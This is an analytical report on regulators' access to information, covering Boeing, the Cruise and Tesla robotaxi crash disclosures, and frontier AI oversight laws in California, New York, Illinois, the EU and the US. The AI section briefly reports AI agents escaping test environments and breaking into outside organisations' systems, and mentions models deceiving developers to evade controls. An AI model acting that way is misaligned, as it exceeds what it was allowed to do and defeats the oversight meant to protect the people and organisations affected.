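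After a door plug blew out on Alaska Flight 1282, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, concluded that the FAA had failed to make sure Boeing dealt with "repetitive and systemic" departures from its own manufacturing procedures, Michigan Public (2025) reported. The board also said, in *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, that Boeing's voluntary system for finding safety risks was inadequate and had no formal FAA oversight. Both Boeing and the FAA had known of chronic problems before the accident, Broderick notes in *Alaska Flight 1282 Probe Spotlights Boeing And FAA Shortcomings*.

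The FAA had known about faults at Boeing for years. By 2015 it had 13 enforcement cases open against the company, over problems that included wrongly shaped fasteners, tools left inside planes and records that subcontractors had falsified. It settled them all for $12 million, with up to $24 million more due if Boeing did not improve, and collected $5.4 million of the additional amount in 2021. Boeing's gross profits over the years when most of the violations occurred were more than $80 billion, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Penalties this small could not have made it worthwhile for Boeing to slow a production line.

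### From reading documents to limiting output

Within weeks of the accident, the FAA barred Boeing from building more than 38 MAX planes a month. It also sent more inspectors into the factories and spent six weeks auditing Boeing and Spirit. The *New York Times* reported that Boeing had failed 33 of 89 checks on MAX production, and Spirit seven of 13. Most of the failures were breaches of approved procedure, such as using the wrong tool or mishandling parts, which do not necessarily make a plane unsafe. In one, Spirit's mechanics had used a hotel key card to check a door seal. Still, a failure rate of more than a third is high for a factory that the FAA was already overseeing. In June 2024 Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told senators that the agency had been too hands-off, with too many paperwork audits and too few inspections.

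Khaleej Times' *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (2026) calls the cap "unprecedented". It had an advantage over fines, which the FAA had to justify one violation at a time. Under the cap, Boeing had to satisfy the FAA before it could raise output. The company had more orders than it could fill, so every extra plane a month was worth a great deal to it. Going from 38 a month to 47, for example, means 108 more planes a year.

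The cap's effect on production is less clear, because Boeing cut output on its own to fix the problems, and then a strike stopped the assembly lines for seven weeks in autumn 2024. The MAX line did not reach the cap of 38 a month until the second quarter of 2025. For more than a year, the cap mostly kept Boeing from planning to rush production, which may have been its main use.

The FAA raised the limit to 42 a month in October 2025. In May 2026, after what both sides called a "capstone review", it approved 47 (AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*). Boeing has since struggled to hold that rate because it cannot make wings fast enough, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* in September. In October it said it aimed to reach 52 a month in 2027 (CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*).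 Stephanie Pope, who runs Boeing's airliner business, says the company uses its own safety risk assessment to decide when it is ready for the next increase. The FAA still has to agree, but part of its evidence again comes from Boeing.

The FAA has also returned some of the sign-offs to Boeing. Since late September 2025, Boeing's representatives and FAA inspectors have issued airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 planes in alternating weeks. Earlier that year, the FAA renewed Boeing's authority to do delegated work for another three years. The alternating weeks could provide a useful comparison, like the re-checks in Gujarat, if the FAA counted the defects that each side found. But Boeing knows whose week it is, so the comparison would be much weaker than a randomized one.

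There are some signs that quality has improved. FAA inspectors reviewed the production lines before each increase, and Boeing tested its factory at 47 a month before it asked for approval. Its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, says the Renton plant could not reach 57 a month with its present safety and quality processes, which suggests that those processes now limit production as they did not before. He also cites good reports from customers. But Ortberg has a commercial interest in reassuring buyers, and the FAA's public statement on the increase to 47 refers to "extensive reviews" without giving a defect rate before or after. In 2024 the FAA and Boeing agreed on six measures to track, including hours of rework and shortages of parts. Publishing the results would settle the question better than these assurances do.

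### Weighing delegation

The strongest evidence for delegation is the safety record of US airlines. Between 2010 and 2018 they flew more than ten million flights a year and had one passenger death, while manufacturers' employees did most of the certification work. But fatal accidents are so rare that one good decade is weak evidence about a delegation programme that had only just started, and many of the planes in service had been certified before it began. Boeing developed the 787 and the MAX under the new programme, and both were grounded worldwide, the 787 for three and a half months in 2013 after its batteries caught fire.

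The MAX also gives some support to the idea that the expertise lies with the manufacturer. A Boeing representative asked about the single sensor 15 months before certification, and nobody at the FAA is known to have done so. But the route from that engineer to the agency failed. An international panel of aviation regulators, which reviewed the certification at the FAA's request, recommended that representatives be able to speak to FAA engineers without fear of punishment. The panel also thought that if FAA engineers had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a special study of it, and that the study would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' controls.

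Replacing Boeing's representatives with FAA staff would remove the conflict of interest, but it would not be enough. FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own engineers over lightning protection on the 787 and rudder cables on the MAX. In an internal survey completed in early 2020, 56 per cent of respondents in the FAA's certification service thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. One respondent compared meetings with Boeing to a knife fight in which the FAA had brought toy guns. Only a quarter of the staff replied, and the unhappiest may have been the most likely to do so. FAA engineers would still be little more independent than Boeing's representatives if their managers could overrule them at Boeing's request.

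The hardest decision in delegation is which reviews the regulator should keep for itself, because it has to judge how new and how dangerous a system is before it has looked closely. The FAA relied on Boeing's description of MCAS as an extension of something familiar, and governments that depend on AI developers to explain their own models could make the same mistake. A law that Congress passed in December 2020 reduces the FAA's dependence on such descriptions by requiring manufacturers to tell it about any system that can operate critical flight controls without a command from the crew, including how the system could fail, whether or not they consider it new. The law also gives the FAA a say in whom a company appoints as its representatives and makes it an offence for managers to interfere with their work, though Boeing still pays its representatives' salaries.

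## Robotaxi crashes: withheld video and redacted reports

Robotaxis, or self-driving taxis, record almost everything with their cameras and sensors, so they rarely leave a gap like the one at Boeing's factory, where nobody had recorded the removal of the four missing bolts. The company can usually replay a crash within hours, but regulators depend on the company to hand over the part of the recording that matters. Cruise, a San Francisco company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), left the worst part of a crash out of its briefings. Tesla gave federal officials its crash descriptions but for months had them kept from the public.

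### The crash and what Cruise knew

At about 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman on a crossing in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then drove about 20 feet with her underneath, at up to 7 miles an hour. Cruise later explained that the car's software had misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but it was designed to pull out of traffic after a side impact.

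Much of the public evidence about the next three weeks comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and GM hired to investigate. Cruise (2024) filed the report with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services in the state. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors.

Cruise had evidence of the dragging within hours. A contractor at the scene saw blood and skin two or three car lengths from where the car had stopped, and his photographs were in a company database by 2:23 am. At 3:45 am Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, wrote in a chat channel with 77 employees that the car had moved on after first stopping. He told a colleague in the channel that he believed the woman had been under the car. More than 100 people attended a 6 am crisis meeting where participants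 discussed the car's second movement. At 6:28 am, employees received a link to the complete 45-second video from nine cameras. It had been ready for four hours, but Cruise's system notified nobody until it had finished processing the rest of the car's data.

Cruise's leaders had spent the night dealing with news coverage. Early stories blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan, and one executive wrote that the company was "under siege". The communications team was telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman. The team did not know this was wrong when it drafted the statement. At 6:45 am senior leaders discussed the dragging and decided not to correct the company's public account, and staff kept giving reporters the false statement into the afternoon. The head of communications reasoned that Cruise had no obligation to share anything with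 the press.

### What each audience saw

Cruise planned to treat officials differently, by playing them the full video and waiting for questions, which employees called letting the video speak for itself. Wood showed the video from his home, over an internet connection that kept failing.

| Audience on 3 October | What Cruise showed or said | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Full video twice, over a poor connection | The mayor's adviser reportedly noticed the car move again but did not ask about dragging |
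| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator | Full video two or three times, with freezes and blackouts; Wood once paused it at the impact and did not resume | Cruise sent the file at 1:40 pm that day |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued Cruise's driverless permits, and the highway patrol | Disputed | Cruise sent the file on 13 October |
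| California Public Utilities Commission | A phone call that left out the dragging; Cruise's employee says he offered the video, and the commission's analyst swore that he did not | Cruise sent the file on 19 October, the day it was due |
| City transport, police and fire departments | Full video, with no faults, as many as six times | Officials asked whether the car had moved with the woman under it, and Cruise said yes |
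| Reporters | A clip that ended at the impact | Forbes reported the dragging on 6 October |

Before the NHTSA meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel, Alicia Fenrick, called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and the team prepared an answer in case regulators asked about it. The regulators did not ask, because they had not seen the movement clearly. During the meeting, someone remarked that the last thing you would want to do is move the car with a pedestrian underneath. Cruise's employees disagree about whether Wood or a regulator said this first, but none of them told the regulators that the car had done it.

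The city officials saw a working video and immediately noticed that the car started moving again. Two of the four Cruise employees in that meeting had never seen the full video, and one compared the car starting again to a "jolt of lightning". A clear showing would therefore probably have been enough for the other agencies too. Because Cruise did not tell those agencies about the movement aloud, whether they learned of a serious injury depended on one employee's home internet connection.

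On 4 October Aaron Peskin, president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, told a Forbes reporter that he understood the car had dragged the woman 20 feet or more. Cruise chose not to answer the reporter's questions. The DMV heard about the car's movement from another government agency, and on 10 October it asked Cruise for full footage. Cruise first showed it a nine-minute recording without footage from the lower front cameras, which had the clearest view. Officials objected, and Cruise uploaded the 45-second video the same day.

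NHTSA also required written reports, which had to describe events before, during and after the crash. A paralegal drafted the first and sent it to two company lawyers and the communications director. Cruise changed the draft to say that the Nissan had "deflected" the woman rather than "launched" her, but nobody discussed mentioning the dragging. The second report, a week later, listed no updates, and no lawyer read it. Cruise first described the dragging in its third report, on 3 November. By then NHTSA had known for a month, because its staff had watched the video Cruise sent on the first afternoon.

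### Two accounts of the DMV meeting

The California DMV (2023) said in its order suspending Cruise's testing permit that Cruise showed footage only up to the car's first stop and did not disclose any later movement. It said the omission hindered its ability to judge whether the cars were safe.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played the full video, or tried to, and that connection problems had probably kept officials from seeing the end. It said the evidence so far did not establish that anyone at Cruise meant to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials.

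Several facts support the law firm's reading. The team had agreed beforehand to show the full video, and Wood apologised to a colleague for "bandwidth issues" just after the meeting. Cruise also sent NHTSA the file and showed it to the city that afternoon, which it would have been unlikely to do if it wanted to keep the video secret. However, the agenda for the DMV meeting linked to a 12-second clip that stopped before the Cruise car hit the woman. The meeting notes mention no connection problems, and one Cruise employee who attended agrees with the DMV that the full video was not shown. A forensic check of Wood's computer did not settle the question.

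Cruise's conduct after the meeting is harder to defend. Soon afterwards, Fenrick wrote to a colleague that no regulator had really noticed that the car had moved after running over the woman. Other employees recalled hearing that the company was lucky the DMV had not picked up on it. People at Cruise therefore knew, or strongly suspected, that the DMV misunderstood the crash, and whatever anyone had intended during the meeting, they chose not to correct it.

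The law firm interviewed no regulators for its inquiry and could not reach some contractors who had been at the scene, partly because Cruise had since laid people off. Its clients were the two companies with the most to lose. Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, argues that Cruise misled the public and at some point began doing so intentionally. The law firm's evidence supports that view better than its conclusions do. Smith also objects to the heavy redactions in the engineering study attached to the report, which conceal even how many cameras the car uses.

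In November 2024, Cruise admitted in a deferred prosecution agreement with the US Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. The admission concerned Cruise's written reporting to NHTSA, not the DMV meeting. Quinn Emanuel had attributed the problems with that reporting to lawyers misunderstanding the rules. Still, the admission makes the finding of good-faith mistakes seem too generous.

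### The fines and the permit

The three fines were small and late, totaling about $2.1 million. In January 2024 Cruise offered the Public Utilities Commission $75,000 to settle its case, and in June the commission approved a penalty of $112,500. In September Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports, and the agreement with the Justice Department added $500,000.

The DMV had acted much sooner, suspending Cruise's permits to run driverless cars on 24 October 2023, 22 days after the crash and 11 days after it received the full video. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites both the cars' unsafe performance and misrepresentation of safety information. The suspension took effect immediately and had no end date, and asking for a hearing would not delay it. Cruise could still test cars with a human driver. To get its permits back, it had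 to satisfy the DMV on several points, including why it had not shared complete data at first.

Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, phoned the head of the DMV that morning to ask for another way to settle the matter, which he later called a "Hail Mary". Two days later Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere, including in Arizona and Texas, where the DMV had no authority. Cruise told federal regulators in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* that the pause would give it time to address the risk, and it recalled the software on 950 vehicles. Vogt and several other senior people left, and the company laid off nearly a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 GM (2024) announced that it would no longer fund Cruise's robotaxis, citing the considerable time and resources the business would need.

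The suspension does not explain all of that, since GM also had commercial reasons to stop. But the suspension stopped the whole California service in a day, while none of the fines would have taken any cars off the road. Like the FAA's limit on Boeing's production, the suspension put the burden of proof on the company.

A threat that large should also make concealment not worth the risk. Cruise gained at most a few days of better headlines by keeping quiet about a crash that happened on a busy street, in front of witnesses and a fire crew. Its leaders do not seem to have weighed this. They were concentrating on the press, and Vogt said he learned only later what his staff had and had not told the DMV.

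### What General Motors knew

GM owned about 79 per cent of Cruise's parent company, so the case bears on whether an owner learns more than a regulator does. There is little sign that GM did. According to the report Cruise filed, Cruise largely operated independently of GM. GM appears in that report mainly in late October and early November, when it urged Cruise to include the dragging in the third NHTSA report. By then, NHTSA had already had the video for about a month.

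GM may have known much earlier. As Smith points out, Quinn Emanuel quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but did not mention GM's. It did not name anyone at GM who had spoken to Cruise or say when GM first heard about the dragging. There is clearer evidence that GM controlled Cruise. It sent its own managers into Cruise's legal, government affairs and communications teams after the suspension, and a year later it ended the business.

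### The federal crash-reporting order

NHTSA does not issue permits for robotaxis, but it can investigate vehicles and require recalls when it finds a safety defect. It has to learn about crashes first, so since 2021 it has required companies to report them under a standing order, currently the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and the more common driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human stays responsible. A crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, so a company cannot leave out a crash just because its software handed control back at the last moment.

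Companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends anyone to hospital, involves hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, or sets off an air bag. For automated systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle has to be towed. Robotaxi companies report less serious crashes monthly, such as those they expect to have caused more than $1,000 in damage.

A company may ask NHTSA to treat three items as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative, a written account of what happened. NHTSA publishes the rest, and the order states that companies have no assurance of secrecy for it. That wording matters legally because the Supreme Court's 2019 decision concerned information that firms had given the government under an assurance of privacy.

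A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully faces a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day. The maximum for a related series of violations is about $139 million, which a single violation would take almost 14 years to reach. Cruise's first report remained incomplete for 31 days. If NHTSA treated that as one violation, the penalty at the current rate would be at most about $864,000.

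The 2025 version relaxed the rules. It extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes, which had been one day when Cruise filed its reports. Companies also no longer have to report a crash of a driver-assistance car only because the car needed towing. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports argued that the government should have strengthened the programme instead. The change probably helped Tesla more than most companies, because it has so many driver-assistance cars on the road.

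In May 2026, Consumer Reports (2026) sent comments on NHTSA's plan to extend and modify crash reporting. A further notice invited comments until 25 June, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*. The present order was issued in April 2025 and runs for three years.

### Tesla's missing narratives

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in each car to monitor it. By February 2026 it had reported 14 crashes there, two of which caused minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. The public could see that a car had hit a fixed object or another vehicle, but not how the crash happened, because Tesla had claimed that the entire narrative in every report was confidential. Electrek (2026) reported that every other company reporting automated-driving crashes,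 including Waymo, Zoox and the driverless-truck company Aurora, published full descriptions.

In August 2025, NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into Tesla after finding that it had reported crashes several months after they happened, although the order allowed one to five days. Tesla told the agency that a fault in its data collection had caused the delays and that it had corrected the fault. If so, this was closer to Railtrack's problem than to Cruise's, because the cars had recorded the crashes but the company's systems had not passed the records on.

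In March 2026, after NHTSA asked for more data on eight of the crashes, Tesla argued in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) that releasing the material would cause substantial competitive harm. Tesla said the data would show rivals what the software can do, which data the cars capture and transmit, and how the company investigates incidents. It also said it guards this information closely even inside the company.

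The argument is reasonable for detailed sensor logs, which might help a competitor work out how the system perceives the road, but much weaker for a paragraph describing how a car hit a fence. Tesla seems to have accepted this in part. Electrek reported that by May the company had filed new versions of its older robotaxi reports without the confidentiality claim, which made public the narratives of 17 crashes between July 2025 and March 2026.

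At least two of the crashes happened while a remote employee was driving. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, citing TechCrunch, describes one from July 2025. The monitor in the car asked for help, and a remote operator took over, sped up, and drove over the curb into a metal fence. Readers of the redacted report could not have known that a person was driving. They needed that fact to judge both the software, which did not cause the collision, and the service, which depended on remote driving that could also fail.

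Later reports have been more useful. A narrative from September 2026 describes a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas driving over a pothole at about 29 miles an hour, and a passenger later said they had sought medical care (The Machine Record, *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*). In November, Motorhead found five cases of remote operators intervening in crashes listed in the latest federal data (*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, 2026). Motorhead is a persistent critic of Tesla, but anyone can now check the count. The reports will matter more as Tesla expands. Its Cybercab service had eight crashes in its first two months (Loynds, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, 2026).

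### What Waymo publishes

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has the largest American robotaxi service and publishes much more. It leaves its crash narratives unredacted and posts its driverless mileage, its crash counts by city, and the ID numbers of the matching federal reports, so outsiders can check the counts against the reports. In March 2026, Electrek put Waymo's fleet at more than 2,500 cars and their driverless total at over 127 million miles.

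The federal order requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, so the reports alone don't give a crash rate. If a company reports 14 crashes, that is one every 50,000 miles if its cars drove 700,000 miles, but one every 500,000 if they drove 7 million. Because Waymo's mileage is public, researchers could compare its cars with human drivers, and Electrek cites studies that found 85 per cent fewer injury crashes. Electrek calls this research independent, but Waymo employees wrote several of the main studies. The data are public, however, so other researchers can recalculate the figures.

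Waymo has had bad news despite its openness. In 2025 it recalled more than 1,200 cars because faulty software had led them to hit chains and gates, and in January 2026 one of its cars hit a child in Santa Monica. Waymo said the car had detected the child and slowed from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact. Readers can assess that account, whether or not they find it reassuring. But Waymo does not publish everything. In 2022 it sued the California DMV to keep parts of its permit application secret, including details of how its cars handle emergencies, and won a court order.

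### The case for secrecy and who bears the cost

Cruise's reasons for withholding its video differed from Tesla's. Vogt did not want to show the woman's injuries, which is a decent reason for not giving reporters the footage, though the company could have described the dragging in a sentence. Some executives also feared that the city's transport agency would leak the video to hurt Cruise. That fear probably had some basis, since the dragging became public within days of the city seeing the video. But the leaked information was true, and it corrected a false statement that Cruise was still giving to the press.

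Cruise's silence delayed regulators. On the afternoon of 3 October, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had fixed the software. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it because of the cars' overall safety record. The DMV could have grounded the fleet itself if it had understood the crash. Instead, cars that might have responded the same way stayed on California's streets for another three weeks.

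Tesla's redactions hindered NHTSA much less, because its staff could read the full narratives. But the agency lost the chance that a reporter or researcher would spot a pattern before its staff did. State and city officials may have only the redacted public version unless the company or NHTSA gives them more.

Researchers need the narratives to compare companies fairly. Human drivers often do not report minor bumps, while robotaxi companies must report many of them, so researchers have to separate trivial crashes from serious ones and identify who was at fault. Without the narratives, a robotaxi that another driver hit from behind at a red light looks much like one that caused the collision. Withholding them can also hurt the company if most of its crashes were somebody else's fault.

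The public loses the most, because it has no right to see what the regulator sees. Passengers in Austin could not find out that a remote driver might take over their car, or that a remote driver had already crashed. The companies benefit commercially from secrecy while other road users bear some of the risk, which is a good reason for regulators to decide what stays secret and to require a specific justification for each redaction. The same reasoning applies to reports of AI incidents. NHTSA's order already requires confidentiality claims to be narrow, but Tesla's claims covered whole narratives for most of a year.

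## What governments may see inside frontier AI developers

NHTSA learns of robotaxi crashes because they happen on public roads and its standing order specifies which ones a company must report. Officials have much less information about frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic test and use new models internally before releasing them, and outsiders might not see a mistake made at that stage. The laws that let governments see this work are new. California's took effect in January 2026, and the European Union could not enforce its own rules on these models until that August.

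| Regime | What officials can obtain | How they can check it | What they can order or impose | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Published safety frameworks and model reports; private summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | No right to audit or inspect | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation, through the courts | In force since January |
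| New York, RAISE Act | Similar published material; incident reports within 72 hours | A new state office will assess developers | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar published material; summaries of risk assessments | A yearly audit by an outside firm | Compliance with the duties to publish and to undergo audits | Signed in 2026 |
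| EU AI Act | Documents on request; safety frameworks, model reports and serious-incident reports | The Commission's own evaluations, with access as deep as model weights and source code | Corrective measures, withdrawal of a model, fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover | Information requests sent; no evaluation or order made public |
| US voluntary framework | Models up to 30 days before release, if the company agrees | Government testing | Nothing | Details unpublished |
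| US export controls | What a company submits to get a licence | Not designed to check a model's safety | A bar on access from abroad | Used against Anthropic in June |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Incident reports, quarterly risk summaries, unredacted assessments | Licensed verifiers with access to records, staff and systems | Emergency orders that can stop development, release or internal use | In committee; a sponsor is rewriting it |

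### California's reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Developers must also publish a report on each new model when they release it.

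Other information goes privately to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The larger developers send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models, every three months unless they set a different schedule. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The public cannot get these summaries and incident reports through California's public-records law.

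SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A company has to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. The same condition applies if the company loses control of a model. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, so the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion apply again. The last covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the company's controls. It requires no injury, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The company is the first to judge whether it has. A robotaxi company, by contrast, must report a bump that it expects to have caused $1,000 of damage. SB 53 was not written for cases like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry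 out tasks on their own, broke into another company's systems without injuring anyone.

Officials can do little to check what they receive. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no right to test a model, send in an auditor or read the assessment behind a summary, although the Attorney General can investigate a suspected violation under general powers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report led by Scott Singer, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies verify the claims. So far California has much more disclosure than verification. The report concludes that the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it learns enough about serious incidents.

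The penalty is also small. If the state would discover a concealed incident one time in five, the expected fine is at most $200,000 per violation, much less than a delayed product launch could cost. Bad publicity and employees who might talk add to the expected loss. SB 53 protects staff who work on these risks when they report a serious danger to the authorities, and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. These provisions may discourage concealment more than the fine does, because a safety engineer can see what a summary leaves out.

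### New York, Illinois and the first audit duty

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, follows SB 53 fairly closely but shortens the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours. It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, to oversee developers. The Act does not require an outside audit.

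Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year and sets rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigns for such laws and offered input on the Illinois bill. It compares AI auditors to financial auditing firms, which have a reputation to protect, and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. But Arthur Andersen approved those accounts despite having a great deal to lose, and the threat of disqualification did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest.

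An audit against a company's own framework can establish that the company kept its promises, but a company with a vague framework will pass easily. Somebody also has to decide who is competent to do the audits, and California passed two laws on this in 2026. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups on standards for independent verifiers, and AB 1405 sets up a registry and bars unregistered firms from offering AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing, but none of these measures changes who hires the auditor.

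### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act gives regulators stronger tools. It applies to all general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for the makers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. These makers must assess and reduce the risks. They also file safety frameworks, model reports and reports of serious incidents, according to the European Commission's guidance on submitting documents. The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules.

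Three articles of the Act give the Commission progressively stronger powers. Under Article 91, it can require a company to hand over documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance. If the answers are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 93, it can then require the company to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

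The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026, allows much more access in an evaluation than JPMorgan's examiners had. Access can include the source code, the weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. Officials can ask for every level of access that the company gives its own employees, and for more.

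The Commission can also make a company switch off logging of the evaluators' activity when the integrity of the test requires it. Otherwise, the company could read the evaluators' questions, learn what officials suspect, and adjust the model to answer those questions better without making it safer. The company may object to the experts the Commission appoints, and the Commission must consider whether those experts have had contracts with any model provider in at least the previous 12 months. The Commission may keep a model off the market as an urgent interim measure before it opens formal proceedings, if it makes a preliminary finding that the company has broken the Act.

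Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for a violation. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the fines apply to a company that ignores a request for information, answers it misleadingly or obstructs an evaluation. Mondaq also notes that officials can inspect premises and interview people about certain AI systems, including those that a company builds on its own model, but the powers it lists for the models themselves do not include entering a company's premises.

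Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the software company Veeam, expects the Commission to issue more corrective orders than large fines in its first year. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), he said that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a penalty. The limit on Boeing's output and the suspension of Cruise's permits suggest he is right.

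### The first requests, and a dispute about testing

The AI Office used the first of these powers within a month. It began sending requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. The documents were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems, a firm may decline to answer a "simple" request, but Mondaq's account of the rules for model providers includes no such option.

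Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received EU information requests. Most concerned training data. Makers of the most advanced models received questions about security, outside evaluation and model monitoring. An EU spokesman said the rules had already forced companies to provide information but would not say what it was, so outsiders cannot yet judge how much the requests have revealed.

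Two of the requests followed security incidents in the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. Officials judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026).

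Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to such incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they begin to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that the current rules do not cover testing and development.

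The official's reading makes sense as policy but is awkward as law, because a company's duties would depend on whether its precautions fail. Even if a court accepted it, officials would gain the right to ask questions only after a model had escaped. They could not use that right to check beforehand that a test environment was secure, unless the company was already selling an earlier model with similar precautions.

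The AI Office is also small. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that it had more than 140 staff in June, over 40 of them in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). By October it had around 125, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and Benifei said this was nowhere near enough. The Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on companies' statements (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026).

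### Waiting for Mythos

Before August 2026, the Commission had to ask developers for access to their models. In April, Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected organisations, which could use it to repair their systems. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, was able to examine it, but the Commission was not. By May, Commission officials had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic and still could not say whether they would get access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. OpenAI offered the Commission its own cybersecurity model without being pressed.

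Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model in late May, and the two sides then negotiated for months over the kind of access. Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* reported that Anthropic had also told the Commission it needed the US government's permission to share the model. In September, ENISA was testing a version called Mythos 5, but neither it nor the British institute got the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

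The delay arose partly because the Commission's binding powers did not begin until August and Anthropic had good reason to be careful with a tool for finding security flaws. Asked in May how the Commission would protect such a model, its spokesman gave no specifics. Even with the new powers, a company can hardly obey a European demand for access if American law forbids it to send the model abroad. An EU official admitted in October that the same problem could arise again.

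### The June order

A June 2026 US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement, so a company could decline without breaking the law.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. These controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, and the department could use them without a new AI law. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that companies now face a licensing system in practice, whatever the executive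 order says.

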